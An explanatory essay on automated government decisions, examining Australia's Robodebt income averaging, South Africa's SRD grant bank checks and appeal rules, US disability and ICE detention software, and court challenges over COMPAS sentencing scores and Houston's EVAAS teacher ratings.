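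Averaging gives the right answer only for people with stable earnings, and many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Someone who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January has half a year of student benefit and half a year of wages in one tax year. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

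Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was normally a reason to investigate, and officials could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Under the scheme, the department instead wrote to the recipient to ask for an explanation. If people did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, it used an average of their annual income. Some people confirmed the annual total because it was correct, and the software then averaged that total.

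This moved the burden of proof to the recipient without any change in the law. The English presumption had to pass Parliament, but in Australia a change to a letter and an online form was enough.

### The department lost cases and kept the rule

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Its members could look at payslips the software had not processed and ask what evidence the department had. Several concluded that an average did not prove a debt. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled this way repeatedly in 2017. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019.

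A first-tier ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in anyone else's case. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons, so a recipient in Perth had no way of knowing that someone in Sydney had already won on the same point. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which did publish its reasons. A ruling there would have publicly upheld averaging or found it unlawful. Instead of appealing, the department accepted the individual losses and went on averaging.

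Losing at the tribunal cost the department little. If 400,000 people get a debt notice, one in a hundred goes to the tribunal, and all of them win, the overturn rate is 100%, but the department still keeps 396,000 of the debts.

Bodies that could have examined the scheme as a whole did no better. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the final report is damning about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against federal agencies, and the Information Commissioner. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

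The government abandoned the rule once a recipient's case reached a court whose ruling the department could not confine to one case. Victoria Legal Aid first backed Madeleine Masterton, but the department cancelled her debt, which left the court little to decide. It then backed Deanna Amato, from whom the government had already taken a tax refund towards an alleged debt. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Days later, it conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth*, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was invalid because the decision-maker had no probative material that could support it. Tribunal members had been giving the department essentially the same reason for more than two years.

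### Refunds, settlements and an unfinished law

Over the scheme's four and a half years, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 it agreed to refund the roughly A$750 million it had collected and cancel the rest. This was a second-level revision, covering all similar past cases.

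Refunds did not compensate people for their distress or the years they went without the money. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, brought a further A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. Divided evenly among 400,000 people, that is A$280 each before legal costs. After the Royal Commission showed how much officials knew, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

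The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission heard that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. Mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence. Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method could become government policy, but she writes in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that the startling part was the "myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest".

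Recommendation 17.1, one of the Commission's 57, called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* lists a clear path to review and plain-language explanations on departmental websites among the framework's elements. The Commission also wanted a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

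More than three years later, the framework does not exist. The government closed a public consultation in January 2025 and in mid-2026 gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework. In November the Attorney-General's department still had no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency's report from Australia. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), summarises it as requiring agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and as generally barring them from automating discretionary judgments. The House of Representatives had not passed the bill by early November.

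From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act that parliament passed in 2024 will require federal agencies and the businesses the Act covers to say more in their privacy policies about automated decisions. They must state what kinds of personal information their software uses and what kinds of decisions it makes, or substantially helps to make, where those decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This is an improvement on present practice. The Information Commissioner's staff checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so, according to IDM. But a privacy policy describes decisions in general, so a recipient with a debt notice would not learn from it how the software had calculated the amount. The amendments also give no right to have a person review the decision.

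Meanwhile, agencies have continued to automate decisions. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has set funding levels for older people who need care, using data that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors cannot override it, and that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower class of support. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors depart from the result, but the lower house had not yet voted on it when the article was published.

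### South Africa's R370 and the bank check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the pandemic had left millions without work. It paid R350 a month until April 2024 and has paid R370 since. It is the only grant for able-bodied adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. The High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the rules tightened.

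From April 2022 people could apply only online. To qualify, they had to receive less than a fixed sum each month, which was R350 at first and has been R624 since August 2022. The social security agency, SASSA, checked this in two ways. Software searched government databases for the applicant's name, including those of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asked the applicant's bank how much money had come in that month. If the two checks disagreed, SASSA went by the bank's answer.

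The legal test was whether the applicant lacked "income or financial support", and both checks measured something else. A person can remain on the unemployment fund's list long after leaving the job that put them there, and the government accepted in court that its databases were unreliable. The bank check could mislead even when its figures were accurate, because it counted every deposit, whatever it was for. If a sister sends R700 to pay for a funeral, the month's total is over R624 and the software records that the applicant has sufficient means. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the groups that challenged the rules, told the appeal court that this gives people a perverse incentive to go hungry to qualify.

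Between March and April 2022, when the new rules came in, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so nearly all of the drop in approvals came from fewer people applying. The income limit had fallen from R595 to R350 and applying online had become compulsory, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed. In March 2023, when the limit was R624, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million, or 59%. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify.

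The best-known estimate of wrongful refusals comes from an October 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, which the judgment cites. The report suggested that the system was falsely rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, because the unemployment data were one to two years old. The estimate predates the April 2022 rules and concerns the databases, so it is of little use for judging the bank check.

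### An appeal on the same evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal of professionals from outside SASSA and the department. Under regulation 6(c), an appellant "may not submit" evidence or information that the original application had left out. The application form, as Twala notes, accepted only answers to its own questions. Applicants had to state how much money they had received in the last month, including gifts, but had nowhere to attach a funeral invoice or a letter from a former employer. They could not know which database would cause a refusal, so they could not answer the objection in advance either.

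That left applicants one way to win, which was to get the database corrected. Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, told the appeal court that SASSA gives refused applicants the reason, that they can correct their details on the relevant database, and that the tribunal then checks the databases again. This may work for someone whose name is on an old list, if the unemployment fund or the tax authority acts in time, which the police failed to do in Walter Barry's case. It cannot work for the person with the funeral money, because the bank's record is already correct and the explanation is new evidence.

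In September 2024 the department said it had approved around 2% of roughly 10 million appeals. Westerdale's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* puts the number approved in the last financial year at about 112,000, which would be closer to 1%. Because SASSA assesses the grant every month, one person may account for several of these appeals.

A department official, John Mokoele, took the refusals as a sign that the checks were working, and said that most appellants now realised an appeal might not help them. Brickhill called a 99% refusal rate "a massive red flag". The rate alone doesn't show who is right, because a tribunal that sees only the data the software used will mostly agree with it, whether the software is right or wrong. But since both sides call the databases unreliable, it is hard to take the rate as a sign that the checks were working. If one in twenty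 of those 10 million refusals had been wrong, an appeal process able to detect errors would have reversed 500,000.

### The judgment and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued, and in January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them on almost every point. He agreed with the government that public money needs safeguards against fraud, and he let the form's questions about money stand. But he reasoned that a safeguard must be there to keep out people who do not qualify, and he concluded that these rules also served to limit how many people qualified, in order to save money. The government expected 18.3 million people to meet the test but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

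The judge called it absurd to make applicants responsible for the accuracy of the state's databases, and struck down both the database check and the bank check. He ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive, so R700 from a sister counts as neither. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He also gave the government four months to produce plans for raising the grant and the income limit and for paying approved applicants on time, since 10% to 15% of them were going unpaid each month. He fixed the appeal rule by deleting "not" from "may not submit".

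The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and offered to widen it. Treasury argued that a wider appeal would correct wrongful exclusions, so the checks themselves could stay. Twala was not persuaded, because an appeal takes time and applicants "do not know where their next meal will come from". Westerdale says an applicant may wait 90 days for the result.

The government's other arguments concern cost and scale. Treasury argued that the bank check was the only reliable proof of means and that without it the grant would become nearly universal. It said counting only regular income would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost. By the time the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026, Treasury put the cost of the wider changes at no less than R93 billion. Its top figure was R139 billion according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, and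 R109 billion according to Roberts. Van Eeden added that human processing of about 15 million people would bring "administrative paralysis".

The paralysis argument is aimed at a demand nobody had made, since the order, as Brickhill pointed out, adds an office counter for the minority who cannot apply online and leaves everyone else in the online system. The cost argument is more serious, because South Africa's finances are weak and judges are badly placed to set a budget. But it supports a smaller grant or a stricter income limit, not a check that refuses the wrong people. Brickhill told the judges that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. Twala also struck down the income limit and the amount of the grant, however, which is a difficulty for Brickhill's side because the government has fewer open ways to save money if the whole order stands.

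The appeal court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when officials briefed parliament. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that about eight million people receive the grant, that the government has extended it to March 2028, and that a permanent replacement policy is on hold until the court decides. In South African law an appeal normally suspends the order, so Twala's changes have not taken effect. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) says Treasury has meanwhile used budget conditions to press SASSA into applying similar verification to grants for children, disabled people and older people. This is one litigant's account of the other's conduct, but if it is right, similar checks will already have spread to several other grants by the time the court rules on this one.

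### Two ways for an appeal to fail

An Australian with old payslips could win because the tribunal admitted evidence that the software lacked. The tribunal also identified the general flaw in the method, but nothing required the department to apply that finding beyond the individual case. South Africans could hardly expose a flaw on appeal at all. Australia therefore needed to require the department either to challenge a ruling that its method was unlawful or to stop using the method, while South Africa needed to admit evidence such as the funeral invoice.

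Admitting new evidence would not be enough on its own. The government reads the regulations as counting a gift as financial support, so an applicant who proved that the R700 was a gift would have proved the government's case. New evidence helps only if the rule gives it some weight, so Twala's definition of income matters as much as the deleted "not".

Correcting a common error one appeal at a time also takes a lot of work. Ten million appeals a year at 15 minutes each come to 2.5 million hours, the work of about 1,400 full-time reviewers. If the software stopped treating every deposit as income, many of the refusals that lead to these appeals would not happen.

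A ruling like Carney's would now be much harder to bury in Australia. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and has a panel for cases that raise issues of wider importance. The department would still have to act on the ruling.

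## When official forms remove options: US disability claims and immigration detention

South Africa's online form gave refused applicants nowhere to put their evidence. In the United States, government software has placed similar limits on officials. When an agency makes its staff decide cases through a program with fixed screens and menus, the program's designers can make some conclusions easy to reach and others difficult or impossible, without any change in the written law. This may have happened to a small degree in disability claims, and it certainly happened in immigration detention. The disability tool consisted of questions and required fields, and the detention tool scored people by fixed rules, so neither needed AI.

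### Five steps and a generated explanation

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. The law requires a severe and lasting impairment that rules out both the claimant's past work and any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Examiners at state agencies apply this test in five steps:

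1. Is the claimant earning more than a set amount? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the impairment severe? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is it on the agency's list of disabling conditions, or equal to one that is? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Could the claimant adjust to other work, given their remaining abilities, age, education and experience? If not, the claim succeeds.

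The SSA handles millions of claims a year, and a task force on AI and disability benefits described an unprecedented backlog in its *Phase One Report* (2025). The agency had good reason to want every examiner to work the same way. Its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) led examiners through the steps on a series of screens and used their answers to generate a Disability Determination Explanation, the official account of the decision. If the claimant appealed, an administrative law judge read this document, and a federal court might read it too.

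eCAT did some good. In 2011 the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that it produced better documented decisions and helped the offices that hold appeal hearings. An examiner working without such a tool can also leave out a reason, and may leave out more of them.

An explanation can look complete even when the software has left out a relevant option. Age, for example, can decide the fifth step. Under the agency's guidelines, a 55-year-old with a high school education, unskilled past work and the strength for only light work counts as disabled, while a 54-year-old with the same history falls in a younger group and counts as not disabled. The agency therefore instructs examiners to consider whether to treat someone just short of the next age group as already in it, and eCAT had a section for recording this.

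Suppose a new version had dropped that section. An examiner might not think of the question, and the explanation would still look complete because it would state the claimant's age and cite the matching rule. A judge could not tell whether the examiner had rejected the argument or never considered it. A good lawyer might notice the date of birth, but an omitted judgment about pain or concentration leaves no such clue. An administrative law judge decides the claim afresh, but only for claimants who ask for a hearing.

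### The rule that eCAT blocked

In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, data scientist Eli Talbert (2026) argues that this kind of design can amount to unannounced lawmaking. He reports that the SSA changed eCAT in version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. The agency announced the change in a staff message, numbered as one from 2014, and did not amend the regulation. Talbert concludes that the SSA changed how its legal standard worked by changing the software.

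Under the agency's own manual, however, examiners can use the medical-vocational rules, which are the guidelines for the fifth step, in two ways. When a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work history all match a rule, it directs a determination, meaning that it settles whether the claimant could do other work, as it does for the 55-year-old. When the match is incomplete, the rule is only a framework to guide the examiner's decision.

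Rule 204.00 concerns people whose limitations are not of physical strength, such as those with anxiety or poor eyesight. It "never directs a determination", according to the Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024). The manual gives two examples in the Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024):

- A 35-year-old former dishwasher with low IQ scores, who needed constant prompting and had punched a colleague, cannot meet the basic mental demands of unskilled work. The examiner should approve the claim.
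- A 30-year-old former food-mart clerk has been too anxious to work with the public since a robbery, but can still work with colleagues and supervisors. The examiner should refuse the claim, because plenty of unskilled jobs remain.

Both cases come under Rule 204.00, and the examiner has to work out what each person can still do. An examiner who used the rule to decide the answer would have skipped that work.

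So the software blocked something that examiners were already not allowed to do. These manual pages date from after the change, but they cite rulings from 1983 to 2001. The block probably also helped some claimants. When an examiner refuses a claim using a rule only as a framework, the Social Security Administration must have evidence that suitable jobs exist, as it reminded staff in January 2025. It does not need that evidence when a rule directs the refusal.

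This does not affect Talbert's description of the mechanism, but it removes the main example of it in disability claims. eCAT also had text boxes where examiners could explain themselves in their own words, so they could still record a reason that was missing from the menu.

Small design choices can still affect what examiners write down. The Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, a 2019 message about eCAT's successor, told staff where to enter information that the manual required. One required item, the examiner's explanation of how far a claimant's mental condition limits work, could go in a text box marked optional. Some busy examiners will presumably leave that box empty, and a judge would then see the conclusion without the reasons.

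### How "release" disappeared

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. Its officers are supposed to consider whether a person is dangerous or likely to abscond. In 2012, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, adopted a tool called the risk classification assessment, which scored both risks and recommended what to do. The department meant the tool to reduce detention, according to Koulish and Evans (2022), who studied data that ICE had to release under freedom of information law.

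According to The Intercept (2020), ICE records show that the agency removed the tool's option to recommend bond (release in exchange for a payment) in 2015. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. After that, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and ICE also changed it to refer cases two-thirds less often. It recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

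Homeland Security said it had "removed the system recommendation of 'release'" to align the agency's processes with an executive order by President Trump, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release". Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reported that ICE said the tool could still make recommendations about bond. That statement is hard to reconcile with the records The Intercept describes.

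Officers could still override the tool and release someone, so the change might have made little difference. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested this with regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions shortly before a sudden change with decisions shortly after it. If the people ICE arrested and the general mood among officers changed only gradually, a jump on the day of the change must come from the change itself.

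Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention far more often, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Before June 2017, the tool did little to stop officers from detaining people. They overrode well over half of its release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman compares this with a study of criminal courts, where judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Judges are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to the supervisors who check their decisions.

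Hausman's data don't include race or nationality, so they cannot show whether the change affected some groups more than others. ICE changed how it scored flight risk at the same time, and Hausman cannot separate that effect from the effect of removing "release". Either way, the cause was a change to the software. But the policy had begun to get stricter earlier. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York City area, found that officers were already departing from release recommendations in February 2017. This is a reason to trust Hausman's comparison around a single date more than a comparison of whole years.

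### What the lawsuits brought out

Outsiders learned most of this from ICE records that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested in July 2018 and then sued to get. ICE had used the tool for about eight years before Evans and Koulish (2020) published its scoring method in *Manipulating Risk*. Until then, nobody outside the government had been able to read it.

A second lawsuit, in early 2020, challenged the detentions themselves. In a declaration to the court, the NYCLU (2020) counted the people whom the tool had rated low on both flight risk and danger. Up to 5 June 2017, ICE detained 465 of these 874 people (53%) without bond. After that date, it detained 310 of 322 (96%) without bond. The figures overstate the software's effect, because they cover several years on one side of the date and ICE's practice had begun to harden before it. They are still strong evidence that a low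 score no longer helped people avoid detention without bond.

A detainee who wins release changes only their own case, which is the first level of revision. The form still offers the same options for the next person. The setting that limits those options is harder to challenge because ICE never issued it as a rule.

### When a setting needs public notice

Under US law, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before the rule can bind anyone. Rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure are exempt. Courts look at practical effect, so a document or practice may need notice and comment if it constrains officials' discretion across cases, whatever the agency calls it. Talbert argues that software should count when three conditions hold together:

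- Officials must use it for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits the lines of reasoning that the law permits them to follow.
- Its output becomes part of the official record that courts review.

An agency would reply that such a tool only organises individual judgments, that the examiner or officer still decides each case, and that the order of the screens is procedural. Talbert answers that an official can adapt an individual judgment to the facts, but nobody handling a case can adapt a constraint that the designers fixed before it began.

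The reply works well for eCAT. Examiners had to use it and its output entered the record, but the block on Rule 204.00 did not remove any permitted line of reasoning, so it does not meet Talbert's second condition. Requiring a comment period for the block would only have let examiners make the mistake for longer.

The reply is much weaker for ICE. Officers may lawfully release a person they think poses little risk, but the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. ICE could point out that officers could still override the tool and that about half of the releases continued, but Hausman's results show that the power to override did not protect the other half. The department also said it had made the change to carry out a policy. The third condition is the difficult one, because the recommendations the NYCLU studied came from a records request, not from individual case files. This condition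 seems too strict where someone's liberty is at stake, because protecting only well-documented decisions would reward an agency for keeping poor records.

Talbert would require notice only when a change substantially alters the available reasoning or significantly affects outcomes. Agencies could check the effect on outcomes before a change goes live by running old cases through the new version, and afterwards by repeating Hausman's comparison on their own data. Talbert would also have agencies disclose the steps the software requires, their order, and what it puts on the record, but would not require them to publish the code.

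Public procedure can affect whether a change goes through. In November 2025 the SSA dropped planned regulations that would have updated its decades-old data on occupations and changed who qualifies for disability benefits. Experts had said that thousands would lose benefits, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Critics knew about the SSA's plan in advance, whereas ICE's change came to light after it had taken effect.

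Some scholars want such tools to be used more. Chugh (2022) argues that risk assessment could strengthen detainees' right to due process, despite ICE's record with it. The software also left evidence in its list of recommendations, which Hausman compared with officers' decisions. That list would not have existed if ICE had simply told its officers to release fewer people.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

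eCAT no longer exists, although Talbert described it in May 2026 as a tool that examiners must use. The Social Security Administration noted in September 2024 that the Disability Case Processing System had completely replaced it. This system was designed to take over from 52 separate ones in the state agencies, so Talbert's questions now apply to its screens. The agency is also bringing medical reviews of existing recipients, which the states used to carry out, to a federal site.

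Talbert reports that ICE is still expanding its use of algorithmic tools. Khanal (2026) argues in *Detained by Design* that risk-assessment algorithms undermine justice in humanitarian cases. The paper appeared in the AILA Law Journal, which immigration lawyers publish.

In 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) began a two-year initiative that gives its examiners a new option to approve some claims on their own authority. They had expedited more than 150,000 cases this way by July 2026, according to the SSA's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). Examiners can use this power only to approve claims, and only those that succeed in full on physical impairments alone. A claimant whose case depends on depression cannot get this faster approval, but the SSA publishes this limit in its instructions, where a lawyer can find it and object.

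## Scores that nobody outside the vendor can check: Loomis and the Houston teachers

ICE kept its scoring method from the public for years, but the agency itself had the method. When a public body buys scores from a company, the officials who use them may know as little about the scores as the people being scored. Two American courts considered this problem between July 2016 and May 2017. The first let judges consider such a score when sentencing, and the second let teachers pursue a claim that such scores put their jobs unfairly at risk. Both kinds of score came from statistical models that use past records and are much simpler than today's language models.

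### What Eric Loomis could see

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a Northpointe product, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen it in 2012 for its own staff to use.

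The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how the software works. The software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. The scores compare the defendant with people who have similar histories, and do not give the chance that this person will reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

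Loomis could see his three scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because Northpointe treats that as a trade secret. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court did not even know whether it was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis thought that being a man raised his score, while the state said the software only compared him with other men.

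### Why the court allowed the score

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and earlier courts had ruled against judges who relied on reports that the defendant never saw. The justices found Loomis's position different because he had seen the same assessment as the judge, could check the 21 answers, and could argue from other facts that the scores were wrong.

But this let Loomis check only what went into the calculation, not the calculation itself. If he had found a mistake in the number of arrests, he could not have told how much it changed his score.

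Studies of COMPAS disagreed. A New York study found it 71% accurate. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending, and a 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. The news organisation ProPublica found that in one Florida county Black defendants were far more likely than White ones to be wrongly rated high-risk, but Northpointe disputed this. Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

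Loomis also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, not on data about a group. The court agreed that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise a constitutional problem. The Department of Corrections says that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record. But the court thought the score could add useful information as one factor among several. It also accepted COMPAS's use of sex, on the ground that this made the scores more accurate.

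The court therefore allowed the score within limits. Judges may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the vendor keeps its method secret;
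- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular re-checking as populations change;
- it was developed for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update these warnings as new studies came in. But a judge who reads that some studies have found bias still does not know how far to discount a score of nine. One judge may ignore the score and another may give it as much weight as before, and defendants cannot find out which their own judge did.

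The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices upheld the sentence and that the developer of COMPAS says he did not design it for sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

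The ruling relied heavily on the trial judge's later statement that COMPAS had only reinforced the other evidence and that the sentence would have been the same without it. This reasoning is weak because COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so a high score largely counted the same evidence twice. Courts also have no use for the scores unless they sometimes change a sentence, and defendants whose sentences change need a way to check their scores.

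Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model with just four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If that is generally true, courts could get equally good predictions from a formula anyone can read.

### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. A value-added model tracks pupils from year to year to estimate how much each teacher contributed. An earlier study of the district, *Value-Added Assessment System in the Houston Independent School District*, notes that it was still uncertain whether such models classify teachers accurately.

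The district licensed a model called EVAAS from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the calculation has three steps in outline:

1. The software compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for that grade or course.
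2. It divides the result by its standard error, a measure of how far the figure could be off by chance.
3. It sorts the teacher into one of five categories. An index of 2 or more is "well above" average, an index below −2 is "well below", and anything from −1 up to 1 counts as no detectable difference.

Suppose a teacher's pupils gain three points less than average. With a standard error of 1.49, the index is −2.01 and the rating is "well below"; with a standard error of 1.51, the index is −1.99 and the rating is "below". An expert for the teachers said there was no meaningful difference between two such results.

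Dividing by the standard error also pushes teachers with small classes towards the middle category, however good or bad they are, because fewer pupils make the result less certain. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS* lists this among the findings of the teachers' experts, who also found that the scores could not distinguish weak teaching from a bias against people who teach English learners. The experts were witnesses for one side, but the point about class size follows from the formula.

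In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. Between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

Teachers could not check their scores because SAS did not show its code to them or the district, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could but still could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and could change everyone else's results.

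The problem arises because each teacher's score is relative to other teachers' scores. If there were only ten teachers, with classes of equal size and an average pupil gain of 50 points, correcting a data error that had recorded one teacher's figure as 40 instead of 60 would raise the average to 52. The other nine would drop two points relative to the average without having done anything differently. In a state as large as Texas, one correction would move the average only slightly, but a hundredth of a point can change the category of a teacher near a boundary. The judge concluded that teachers could not verify their own scores without the data behind everyone's.

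### Why the teachers' claim survived

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014, and the district asked the court to reject their claims without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to reject one of the four, the claim that the scores denied teachers a fair procedure. Under the US Constitution, a school district that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected contract must give reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. How much more procedure is due depends partly on the risk of mistakes and the value of extra safeguards. Texas teachers could cross-examine witnesses at a hearing, but the district could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

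Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because a second laboratory can repeat a drug test if it has the sample, while nobody outside SAS could recalculate a score.

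The district replied that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. This argument had worked in Wisconsin, but Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, the classroom ratings were not independent evidence against a low-scoring teacher.

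Smith accepted that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its code, but reasoned that a public agency cannot use a company's trade secrets as an excuse for violating its employees' rights. The remedy was therefore to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost their other three claims, including the argument that the scores were a poor measure of teaching. Under the standard for that claim, a method only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and Smith ruled that even a blunt tool passes. Growth in test scores would therefore have been a lawful target even if it was a bad one. Smith distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and whether the score measured good teaching, and the surviving claim concerned only the calculation.

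Smith's ruling was not a final verdict, so the case could still have gone to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, to set up a panel that includes teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) also reported the restriction on dismissals. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement revised the rule (the third level), but the union's summary of the terms includes nothing for teachers who had already left.

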